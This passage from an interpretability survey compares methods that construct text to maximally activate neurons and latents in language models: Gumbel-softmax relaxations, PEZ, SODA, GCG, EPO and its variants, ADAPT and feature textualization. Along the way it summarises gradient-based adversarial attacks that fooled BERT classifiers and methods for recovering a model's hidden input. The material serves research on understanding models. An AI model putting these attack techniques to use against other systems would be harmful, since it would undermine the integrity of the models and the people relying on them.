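where sⱼ is the dot product of token j's embedding with the gradient of f, and s̄ is the weighted average of these dot products over all tokens. The factor pⱼ means that a token with almost no weight gets almost no update, however good it might be. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a sense of the scale. In a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, setting one entry of x to 20 and the rest to 0 gives that token a weight of about 0.99994. Each of the others is left with about two billionths, and the softmax's derivatives nearly vanish. Optimisers that rescale small gradients, such as the widely used Adam, can only partly make up for this.

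Bäuerle and Wexler's other explanation is that a neuron may respond strongly to a word but not to words with similar embeddings. One neuron fired strongly on "for", but none of the nearest neighbours they displayed would have made the list of its 30 most activating words. If the activation is high at one point and low all around it, the gradient elsewhere gives little information about where that point is. Restoring "hands" to the mixture wouldn't solve this problem, because sⱼ itself would be misleading.

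They also recorded an entire layer's activations on a sentence, then used the method to search for an input that reproduced them, starting from a random sentence of the same length. This worked comparatively well, especially in early layers. In later layers, the search sometimes returned words with related meanings, such as "interests" for "duties". So the relaxation could find real tokens in BERT when the target was a whole layer's activations, which provide far more information than one neuron's activation.

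So BERT's size doesn't fully explain the failures. The two studies also differed in the units they targeted, the length of the input and the starting point, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Bäuerle and Wexler's description of the Gumbel-softmax mentions the softmax and the temperature but not the noise. If their runs had no noise, it would have been harder for a word like "hands" to come back.

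### What later relaxations changed

Most later work on relaxations has had other goals, such as fooling a classifier or recovering a hidden prompt, but several of the methods address the problems that appeared in BERT.

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) used the Gumbel-softmax to optimise token probabilities, then drew up to 100 real texts from them and tested each on the model. If one text lost its effect, they could try another, whereas a method that keeps only the most likely tokens produces a single text. They also added terms to the objective for fluency, measured by a language model, and for similarity to the original text. Both can be computed on mixtures of tokens, so gradients flow through them as well.

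This attack reduced BERT's accuracy on a set of news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%, so a relaxation can work on BERT even when the objective is a single number. Fooling a classifier is easier than activating a neuron as much as possible, though, because many different edits can change the classifier's prediction.

It may also have helped that Guo and colleagues initially set the original token's entry to 12 or 15 instead of 20. With a vocabulary of BERT's size, a value of 12 gives the original token a weight of about 84%, and gives each alternative about 2,500 times the weight it would have at 20. The search can therefore start near a real sentence and still move to other tokens.

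PEZ, a method that Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, measures the effect of real tokens at every step. It keeps a continuous vector e for each position and repeats two operations:

1. Find the token embedding e′ nearest to e, and compute the gradient of the objective at e′.
2. Apply that gradient to e, not to e′.

Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each update moves the vector e 0.1 to the right. A method that rounds to the nearest token after every update moves e from 0 to 0.1 and back to 0 forever. PEZ keeps the unrounded vector, so after six updates e is at 0.6 and the nearest token changes. The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes the more general form of this idea, the straight-through estimator, as a heuristic for passing gradients through a discrete choice. PEZ doesn't use a mixture of tokens, so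 there is no mixture whose activation could disappear when it is replaced by a single token at the end. But PEZ still uses the gradient at one token to find another, so it would still have difficulty finding "for" if a neuron fires on that token and none of its neighbours.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, returned to the softmax without Gumbel noise and tried to recover a model's exact input from its output. Their algorithm, SODA, multiplies every entry of x by a number slightly below 1 at each step. This pulls the weights back towards equality, so a nearly eliminated token can regain some weight. SODA also clears the optimiser's memory at regular intervals and, less often, restarts from new random values. At every step it runs the model on the most likely real tokens and stops if they reproduce the output.

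On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method. The comparison included PEZ and two methods that swap whole tokens. SODA's success rate on this model fell from 98.5% for five-token inputs to 13.6% for ten-token inputs. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it fell from 42.4% to zero.

The amount of information in the target mattered just as much. For inputs of up to three tokens, SODA recovered 99.9% of them when given the scores of all 50,257 possible next tokens at one position, but only 1.6% when given just the highest score. A neuron's activation at one position is also a single number. The comparison is not exact, because recovering a prompt requires finding one particular input, whereas any strongly activating text would help to explain a neuron. Still, the result is consistent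 with Bäuerle and Wexler's finding that a whole layer was an easier target than a neuron.

An entropy penalty is another way to force a decision. Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, subtract from the objective a multiple of

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

which is 0 for a single token and about 0.69 for an even mixture of two. They optimised the one-word label of a feature, not the input that activates it, and they tested only artificial features. The search settled on "animal" for a feature that marked animals, but failed on palindromes, which the judging model couldn't recognise even when given the correct label.

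### Has anyone used them on neurons?

No published work tests any of these later methods on the inputs of a neuron in a language model. *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025) uses the Gumbel-softmax for interpretability, but the tokens it selects are pieces of images.

Researchers who construct text to activate neurons and learned directions have mostly moved to editing real tokens. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) gave as reasons the failure on BERT and the fact that activation can disappear when an optimised vector is rounded to a token. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) describe the Gumbel-softmax as an early approach that partly succeeded on smaller models. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) compared four methods on 486 directions learned by sparse autoencoders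 in Gemma 2 2B, and all four searched directly over tokens.

The case against relaxations for neurons therefore rests largely on one set of experiments with BERT, which predates most of the improvements described above. SODA, with its frequent restarts and checks on real tokens, would be easy to adapt by replacing its objective with the neuron's activation. Whether that would beat token editing is an open question. Cardoso and colleagues point out that some of the directions they studied may respond to only a single token in the vocabulary, which would make that token hard to find. Searching through smooth mixtures of thousands of tokens may not be a good way to find it.

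### When a relaxation is worth trying

Exhaustive search is practical when choosing the token for only one position. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 entries, and running the model on each of them is certain to find the best one. Even a vocabulary of 150,000 is manageable on a small model. For two positions, the larger vocabulary gives 22.5 billion pairs, so exhaustive search is no longer practical.

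Relaxations are more promising when several tokens have to change together. Suppose a neuron fires on a two-word name but not on either half. Swapping one word at a time may not increase the activation until both words are in place, whereas a relaxation can raise the weights of both at once. Relaxations also suit objectives with many parts, such as matching a whole layer, or activating one neuron while keeping another inactive. Because the result is a set of probabilities, a single run can produce many texts to test.

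The method needs access to the model's weights and enough memory to compute gradients. It also fixes the number of tokens in advance, because the formulas have no natural way to insert or delete one. If a neuron depends on one rare token, a corpus search or a scan of the vocabulary is probably more reliable.

### Checking that the tokens kept the activation

Optimised vectors can lose much or little of their effect when they are converted to real text. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) optimised embeddings that made image generators produce nearly identical pictures. The effect largely disappeared when the prompt had to consist of real tokens, whether they were found by nearest-token rounding, PEZ or a search over whole tokens. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained vectors to instruct a vision-language model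 in a task. These survived conversion fairly well, and with each vector replaced by its nearest text token, the prompt still beat the untrained baseline on six of eight datasets. Neither experiment involved neurons, but they show that the loss has to be measured each time.

The measurement itself is simple. Run the model on the most likely real tokens, read the neuron's activation, and compute

share retained = (activation on real tokens − activation on the starting text) / (highest activation of any mixture − activation on the starting text)

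If the starting text gives an activation of 2, the best mixture gives 10 and the real tokens give 4, the real tokens retain 0.25 of the mixture's gain over the starting text. For the negative pole of a gated neuron, one first reverses the sign of every activation, because otherwise a result that has switched poles can look like a success.

The highest mixture activation should come from the whole run. At the last step, the temperature is so low that the mixture is almost identical to the real tokens, so the two activations will agree even if both are low. Bäuerle and Wexler's plots of both activations over time show this convergence. Such plots also show when activation was lost. If the mixture's activation drops sharply as the temperature falls, a slower schedule or a restart may help.

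The share can be low even when no better input exists, because a mixture can reach an activation that none of its tokens can, as in the example with "doctor" and "boat". The result should therefore also be compared with the best passage from the corpus. An input that gives 4 has failed if that passage gives 6, however much of the mixture's activation it kept. If the best passage gives only 3, the input may be useful even though it lost three quarters of the gain.

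To find where activation is lost, one can start from the best mixture and convert one position at a time to its most likely token. If the activation falls sharply at the third position, one can try every token in the vocabulary there and keep the best, which would have found "hands". Saving the best real tokens from the entire run also helps, since the last ones don't always produce the highest activation.

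The final check is to write the tokens out as ordinary text and feed that text back to the model, because the tokeniser may split it differently. Guo and colleagues give the example of "jui" and "cy", which join to make "juicy" and come back as "juic" and "y". This affected only about 2% of their tokens, and most of their attacks still worked. A neuron that responds to one exact token could be more sensitive to such changes. If the activation disappears at this stage, typed text would never produce the token sequence that caused it.

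## Searching directly over token sequences

The other way to construct an input is to use only real tokens and edit the text one token at a time. Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹² sequences of 12 tokens, or about 2 × 10⁵⁶. But each sequence has only about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it in one position, and a search can make a lot of progress by repeatedly moving to a better neighbour. Running the model on 600,000 texts for every edit would still be slow, so most methods use the gradient to decide which neighbours to try.

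### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose the token at some position has the embedding e, and ∇f is the gradient of the neuron's activation f with respect to that embedding. For a small change in the embedding, the activation changes by roughly the dot product of the change with the gradient. Replacing the token with one whose embedding is e′ changes the embedding by e′ − e, so the estimated effect of the swap is

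f(new text) − f(old text) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇f

In a made-up example with two-dimensional embeddings, the activation at embedding (x, y) is x² − y − y². The current token is at (1, 0), where the activation is 1 and the gradient is (2, −1). Three candidates give the following results.

| Candidate | Change in embedding | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = +1 | +1 |
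| (1, −2) | (0, −2) | 0 + 2 = +2 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | −3 |

The candidate with the best estimate actually lowers the activation. The gradient gives the slope at the current embedding, but swapping a token jumps to a different embedding, and the slope may change along the way. The estimates can therefore only produce a shortlist, and choosing from it requires running the model on the edited texts and measuring the real activations.

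Estimating the effect of every swap takes little compute. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and multiplying it by the embedding table gives the scores of all 600,000 swaps. Unlike the gradient of the softmax relaxation, a swap estimate doesn't depend on a token's current weight, so the search reconsiders a word like "hands" at every step. The estimate can still be wrong about an isolated token like "for".

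The estimate also fails when a ReLU neuron is off, because its gradient is then zero and every swap gets the same score. The usual fix is to maximise the ReLU's input instead of its output.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the estimate into a search:

1. Compute the gradient at every position of the current text.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest estimates.
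3. Make a batch of new texts, each time picking a random position and a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all of them, keep the text with the highest activation, and start again.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how much the shortlist helps, using 50 latents (directions learned by a sparse autoencoder) from Gemma 2 2B. They revisited recorded GCG searches and tried swapping in tokens from the 1,024 with the best gradient estimates. The swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across that list, although the biggest gains came disproportionately from the top. They also tried tokens to which the language model assigned high probability in that position. Many of these swaps helped too, and some of the successful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, had estimates near the bottom of the whole vocabulary. The gradient is therefore decent at shortlisting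 tokens but poor at ranking them within the shortlist, and a search that relies on it alone will miss some good swaps.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in its objective favours natural language. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which they designed for studying the internals of language models. EPO maximises

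L(t) = f(t) − λ H(t)

where f(t) is the activation on the text t, H(t) is the text's cross-entropy, and λ sets the strength of the fluency penalty. The cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Twelve-token slices of the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treated anything below about 6 as within the range of real text. They also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A cross-entropy of 6 is a perplexity of about 400.

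The penalty λ sets how much activation must rise to offset a one-unit rise in cross-entropy, which is higher for less fluent text. For one neuron, EPO produced the text "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. It also produced a stranger text ending in "example," with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The stranger text scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), the two tie at λ ≈ 0.6, and the more fluent text scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 to 2.00).

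The most useful λ varies from neuron to neuron and cannot be reliably predicted, so EPO searches at eight values at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10.

1. Start with eight texts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty, and shortlist the 512 best tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 new versions of each text, each with one token swapped.
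4. Run the model on all 256 new texts. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the text with the highest L. One text can win several places.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, draw a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the text that does best at that λ, and discard the others.

Thompson and colleagues added the restarts in step 5 because EPO and GCG often got stuck on texts that no single swap could improve. Results are much worse right after a restart, since only one text is left, but within about ten rounds they are typically better than before at every level of fluency. Thompson and colleagues also tried requiring the eight places to go to eight different texts, but this performed substantially worse.

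Each run produces a Pareto frontier, a set of texts in which none beats another on both activation and fluency. A researcher can read these texts in order, from plain language to gibberish, and decide how much fluency to give up for higher activation.

The settings are suited to activations about as large as cross-entropies. If a neuron's activations were a hundred times smaller, the same penalties would far outweigh them, so either the activations or the penalties would have to be rescaled. In Thompson and colleagues' rough experience, a smaller shortlist made the search converge faster but left the text significantly less fluent. They did not tune the settings systematically.

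### What a search costs

One run of EPO tests 300 × 8 × 32 = 76,800 candidate texts, which took about 200 seconds on a single RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Each candidate is 12 tokens long, so a run processes about 920,000 tokens. Scanning 500 million tokens of ordinary text involves as many tokens as roughly 540 runs.

However, the scan covers every neuron in the model at once, while each run of EPO covers only one. Searching for both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take nearly six years at 200 seconds a run. Token search makes sense for a few neurons of particular interest, or for newly found directions that no scan covers yet.

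Comparing the methods by token count may make the search look faster than it is relative to a scan, because a scan is easier to run efficiently. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, timed both on Qwen3.6-27B with a faster GPU, the H200. With texts of 32 tokens, GCG took 275 seconds per target and EPO took 932. Scanning 10 million tokens for 512 targets took a little under an hour in total, about as long as three and a half EPO runs.

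### Neurons in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. To get an unbiased impression, they first ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers and published the whole frontier for each.

| Layer | Highest activation with perplexity under 100 | Highest activation overall | Perplexity of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
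| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,558 |

Requiring fluent text lowered some neurons' activations much more than others. The neuron in layer 17 kept 84% of its highest activation on a readable text, "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or". The neuron in layer 7 kept only 6%. With one run per neuron, it's hard to tell whether the layer 7 neuron responds more strongly to odd text or the search failed to find a fluent trigger.

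Thompson and colleagues tested which tokens mattered by trying 32 replacements for each one and recording the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the activation depends on that token or one close to it. Several different tokens would work in that position if only some replacements cause a large drop. The neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the text, whereas the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also responded to earlier context.

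The most informative case was neuron 5 in layer 10, which they ran 60 times from different random starts. Above an activation of 5, nearly everything that excited it had to do with giving examples:

- ordinary phrases such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", and the Spanish "ejemplo"
- misspellings such as "exmaple", "Exsample" and "For exampl,", the last of which reached 8.06
- combinations that hardly anyone would write, such as "example f.ie.", which reached 7.43

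The tokeniser splits the misspellings differently from the correct word, so a neuron that detected only the token "example" would miss them. This neuron responds to them, probably because earlier layers have already identified the intended word. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. Thompson and colleagues argue that such combinations would be almost impossible to find in training data, and that finding "exmaple" would require scanning a large dataset.

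They compared the results with the 64 top-activating passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the constructed texts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly. The 60 runs processed about 55 million tokens in total, roughly a ninth as many as the scan. This is an advantage for the search if only the "example" neuron is of interest.

But the highest activation varied greatly between runs, from 2.4 in the worst to 10.2 in the best. With cross-entropy restricted to below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Someone who had done only the run that reached 2.4 would have missed the theme, because at activations below 5 the neuron also responds to many unrelated things. One weak run is therefore little evidence about the neuron, and several runs are necessary. It also helps to know the highest activation in a corpus, because a search that ends below it has missed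 something.

Finding texts that strongly activate a neuron doesn't guarantee an explanation either. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO found texts with higher activations than the best passage in the corpus, which reached 4.6. Some contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", some contained list markers such as "1:", and others relied on the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what these had in common. Unlike the unrelated triggers for the "example" neuron, which dropped out as the activation rose, these persisted at the highest activations, so the neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

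### Other targets in the same model

EPO can maximise any differentiable quantity that the model computes. Thompson and colleagues also used it on the model's output, to find texts that make "dog" the most likely next token. They measured success as the gap between the logit of "dog" and the highest logit of any other token. They banned "dog" from the text because otherwise the search often repeated the word. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a gap of 0.97 and a perplexity of 91. Less fluent texts reached larger gaps, such as 3.24 for one that began "canine not running" and had a perplexity of 208.

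They then tried random directions in the residual stream, 50 in each of seven layers, and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. Because some directions are much easier to align with than others, they expressed each result as the number of standard deviations above the average for 1,024 texts of random tokens.

With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest values. When its texts were restricted to a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. Much of EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from using text unlike ordinary language. The scan also handled all 350 directions in one pass, whereas 350 runs of EPO would take about 19 hours at 200 seconds each. A random direction may not represent anything meaningful, so this experiment mostly measures how powerful the search is, not how useful it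 is for explanation.

### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues tested token search on many more targets. In one task from their benchmark, ContextBench, the goal is to produce fluent text that activates a given latent as strongly as possible. They picked the task's 205 latents by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to vary in how often they fire, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they fire on single tokens or across whole passages.

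They also built two variants of EPO that periodically change many tokens at once. Thompson and colleagues and Graham and colleagues had both found that swapping one token at a time tends to fail when a target needs several particular tokens together.

- EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current texts every 50 rounds, ranked by activation, and asks for new ones. Some are cleaned-up paraphrases and others test a guess about what the latent responds to. The new texts join the population and the gradient search continues from there.
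- EPO-Inpainting works every 15 rounds. It freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, then rewrites the rest.

A round of ordinary EPO on Gemma took about a second, so 150 rounds took a little over two and a half minutes. Calls to LLaDA add about 5 seconds to a run of this length, and calls to GPT-4o add about 20.

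For each latent, Graham and colleagues ran the search from three random pieces of web text. They compared the results with top-activating corpus examples and with texts that GPT-4o wrote after seeing those examples and the latent's published description. They scored each text by the latent's highest activation on any token. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, since very low values often come from repeating the same word.

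| Method | Beat the corpus examples | Beat GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% |

These margins are large, but several details weaken the comparison. The win rates appear to cover only the 102 latents from Gemma, since the paper's appendix repeats nearly the same table and limits its results to those. The comparison with GPT-4o covers at most 75 latents, because none of GPT-4o's texts for the others fell in the allowed range. That range excluded more than half of GPT-4o's texts. Without the filter, their average activation rises from 0.45 to 0.68 of the corpus maximum, which is still far below EPO's. The upper limit of 9 is also generous, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, while Thompson and colleagues set the limit for realistic text at about 400.

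The reported activation sizes also need some caution. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the highest one among the corpus examples, so no corpus example should score above 1, but one scored 35. The three EPO methods averaged between 3 and 4 on that scale. The win rates are more reliable because they compare methods on the same latent and don't depend on the scale.

It is less clear whether the two variants are better than plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%, and EPO-Assist beat it on 57%, with an interval that includes 50%. Both had their largest gains on latents that respond to a wide vocabulary. When a latent fires on only one word, an inventive text has less room to improve on examples from the corpus.

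The optimisation target also made a big difference. When Graham and colleagues optimised and scored the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak, EPO beat the corpus examples on only 67% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting on 50%. A high average requires most of the text to activate the latent, whereas a single token can produce a high peak.

The most useful results for explaining latents may be two cases in which the constructed texts contradicted the existing evidence. One latent's corpus examples suggested it responded to present-day celebrities. EPO and its variants activated it more strongly with famous people from the past, so "famous people" would be a better description. Another latent fired mostly on the number "1" but had a misleading description on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o relied on that description and wrote texts that barely activated the latent, whereas the gradient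 searches, which didn't use the description, found the number. Graham and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how many published descriptions were wrong.

### Does the text have to be fluent?

Thompson et al. and Graham et al. assume that fluent text is more useful. Fluent text is closer to the text the model processes in practice, so a trigger that appears in it is more likely to matter. Cardoso et al. question whether the penalty helps anyone find or understand a trigger.

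They first added a penalty to GCG on 50 latents, mostly chosen to be difficult. Larger penalties lowered the activation across the whole set, although a penalty could have raised it by steering the search away from dead ends. Three raters then judged texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. On plain GCG's texts, ratings tended to rise with activation (correlation 0.645), and texts that activated a latent more than its best corpus example overwhelmingly had an understandable pattern, whether or not they were gibberish.

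However, the raters saw the corpus examples and an explanation of each latent that the researchers had written. The ratings therefore show that a reader who already knows the pattern can recognise it in garbled text. Nobody has tested whether fluency would help someone facing an unexplained neuron. EPO's frontier includes strange texts at low penalties, so one can look at both fluent and strange texts.

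This disagreement also explains why the two groups rank the methods differently. EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63% of the 486 latents in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison. ContextBench discarded texts whose cross-entropy fell outside its range, which removed most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues scored activation alone and gave GCG six separate starting texts, while the six texts EPO kept tended to become slight variations on one text. EPO is better when the text has to be reasonably fluent, and GCG with several starts is better when only activation matters.

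### Newer searches

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, addresses the problem of getting stuck by spending more effort on the starting point. It first runs a beam search, which needs no gradients. The search starts with 5,000 single tokens, lengthens them mostly by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and keeps the texts with the highest activations. ADAPT then edits the best texts for 25 rounds. In each round, it picks replacement tokens using either the gradient estimate or the language model's predictions, with equal probability. It divides the texts into three groups and compares them mainly within each group, so that variants of one early success can't replace all the others. A run takes about 80 seconds on one A40 GPU.

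ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and beam search alone on 84.0%. GCG and beam search are worth combining because they failed on different latents, with GCG stronger in early layers and beam search in the last ones.

In another experiment, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from a text that a language model had written and from a string of random tokens. The written text led to a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. But even runs from the same start reached very different activations, with a median spread of 20% of the highest corpus activation. This agrees with the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, and suggests starting from several pieces of real text, such as the neuron's own top-activating passages.

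ADAPT can also maximise two latents at once, which is one way to look for combinations that a corpus leaves out. The objective has to reward balance between the two, because activating one latent alone can maximise a plain sum. For a latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, the search found "Stark magnet", which refers to Tony Stark, a character in the films. Some pairs can't be maximised together, for example when each latent fires only on its own token.

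De Schamphelaere and colleagues report a much less favourable result for token search. They took 64 residual stream vectors that Qwen3.6-27B had produced on web pages and searched for text on which the model's activations pointed in the same direction. The best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the target. GCG and EPO, starting from 32 random tokens, reached only 0.39. GCG beat the corpus on 20% of the targets and EPO on 12%.

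The corpus scan did better partly because real text had produced every target, so similar text was likely to produce a similar vector. Matching a vector of 5,120 numbers also differs from raising one neuron's activation, which can be high for many unrelated reasons. The searches also optimised a slightly different measure from the one De Schamphelaere and colleagues used to score them. Still, the searches used far more compute than the scan and did worse, which is a reason not to assume that a constructed input always beats a found one.

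De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead train a language model to write the text. Their Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM) is a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that takes a direction as input and writes a passage. It is rewarded according to how well the original model's activations on the passage align with the direction. On the same 64 targets, the best of eight passages reached an average similarity of 0.81. Writing 64 passages takes about 3 seconds per target, excluding training, which used 8 million examples and then 300 rounds of reinforcement learning on eight GPUs. That much training is only worthwhile for someone with many directions to study.

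For 31% of the 512 latents, the best of eight passages activated the latent more strongly than any text in the 10-million-token corpus. For 11%, even the best passage did not activate the latent at all. Failures to activate were common for latents that track position, such as those for lists and tables, and very rare for latents about a topic.

The generated passages were also a worse basis for descriptions than corpus text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from one source or the other, then tested the descriptions on passages that neither source had included. Descriptions based on the corpus matched 71% of the passages that activated the latent, compared with 38% for those based on generated text, though the latter were also less likely to match passages that didn't activate it. The generated passages were too similar to one another, so the descriptions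 were too narrow. Choosing a more varied set didn't close the gap. EPO and ADAPT also optimise for strong activation rather than variety, so their results are probably best used to supplement corpus examples.

For individual neurons, the best evidence on token search is still Thompson and colleagues' work on Pythia-12B. The 2026 studies of ADAPT and MAEMs examined directions in the residual stream. Tigges and colleagues constructed text for neurons that year, but they had a model write it from a description. Pythia's neurons are also the older, ungated kind. EPO or ADAPT could be run on a gated neuron, but each pole would need its own set of runs. When the gate's input is strongly negative, both the activation and its gradient are close to zero, so a search that starts from random tokens may have very little signal to guide it. Starting each set of runs from corpus passages for that pole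 would help with this problem, which is specific to gated neurons.

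## Inputs that correspond to no word

Relaxations and token searches both aim to produce real text. A researcher can instead use gradients to optimize the input vector without that requirement, and study the result even if it matches no word. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) did this with hundreds of units in BERT in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. On average, the vectors they found activated a unit about 33 times as strongly as the best single word. The researchers concluded that explaining a unit in words misses most of what it encodes.

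### Feature textualization

The input consists of BERT's start marker, one free position, and BERT's end marker. The free position holds 30,522 randomly initialized weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying these weights by the embedding table gives a vector of 768 numbers, to which BERT adds its usual position and segment embeddings. Gradient ascent then changes the weights to raise the target unit's activation at the free position, while the two markers and BERT itself stay fixed.

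The weights can take any value, as in the unrestricted relaxation that Poerner and colleagues tested, but Baeumel and colleagues didn't convert the result to a token. They ran 5,000 steps for each unit. They used a learning rate of 100, which is unusually large, because the search didn't converge with smaller ones. They picked 77 units at random from the 768 in each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in total. For comparison, they tried each word in the vocabulary in the free position and noted which one activated the unit most.

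| Average over 924 units | Optimised vector | Most activating word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |
| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The difference in length is too small to explain the difference in activation. If activation grew in proportion to length, a vector 1.29 times as long would produce 1.29 times the activation, not 33 times. The gap in activation was slightly smaller in later layers, where the optimised vectors produced lower activations than in earlier layers and the best words produced about the same.

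The optimised vectors didn't resemble words. For one unit in layer 1, the nearest words were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate", each with a cosine similarity of 0.12. The nearest word was the most activating word for only 0.3% of the units. When Baeumel and colleagues plotted the vectors together with the vocabulary, the two occupied separate regions.

### What the nearest word tells us

A cosine of 0.124 is low even compared with the 0.24 that Poerner and colleagues found in their small recurrent network. As a reference point, Baeumel and colleagues report that "sofa" has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". Its cosine with about half of the vocabulary is between 0.1 and 0.2.

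They didn't work out what similarity to expect by chance, but a rough calculation is possible. Cosines between random vectors in 768 dimensions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The largest of 30,000 such values will typically be about 4.1 standard deviations above the average:

4.1 × 0.036 ≈ 0.15

So a random vector would be expected to come slightly closer to some word than the optimised vectors did. The calculation assumes that the embeddings point evenly in all directions, and the "sofa" example shows that they don't. If every pair of words had a cosine of 0.15, the expected value would fall to about 0.14. Either way, 0.124 is no evidence that the optimised vectors are related to any word.

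The last layer may be a partial exception. The average there was 0.159, and the three nearest words for one unit included "contradictory" and "conflicting". This could be a weak sign of meaning, but Baeumel and colleagues showed the nearest words for only three units in that layer.

A high similarity to a word's embedding wouldn't show that a vector works like that word either. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained continuous prompts for GPT-2, which are sequences of free vectors that make a frozen model perform a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. During training, they also pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of a chosen, unrelated text. Across five tasks and 62 texts, the words nearest to the trained vectors overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% on average, and the prompts lost less than 2% of their accuracy. A prompt that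 classified reviews could therefore read as instructions for a completely different task.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) found that even smaller changes can alter a model's output. An optimiser adjusted a prompt's embeddings to make the model's continuations less toxic, and in every trial the nearest tokens were still the original ones. Two vectors can therefore have the same nearest word and affect the model differently, so the only reliable way to learn what a word does to a unit is to feed in the word itself.

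### Do words capture only 3% of a unit?

Baeumel and colleagues call the activation that the optimised vector produces the unit's activation potential. The best word produces an activation of 1.28, which is 3% of the potential of 42.5. They argue that an explanation based on words is unlikely to be faithful if words reach so little of the unit's potential. They direct this criticism at methods such as the Gumbel-softmax, which force the search to end on words and so exclude any better input that lies between or beyond them.

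The 3% figure is weak evidence about faithfulness, because in ordinary use BERT only receives embeddings from its table. Suppose two units respond identically to every possible text, but one also responds far more strongly to some vector that no text produces. Words would capture a much smaller share of that unit's maximum response, even though the same description would predict both units equally well on everything BERT reads.

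A low share can also follow from geometry alone. Suppose a unit takes the dot product of the input with a fixed random vector. Among inputs of a given length, the best one points in the same direction as that vector, and each word's share is its cosine with the vector. By the calculation above, the best of 30,000 words would reach only about 15%, even though the unit is linear. BERT's nonlinear layers give the optimiser more ways to increase the activation, so it isn't surprising that the share is even lower.

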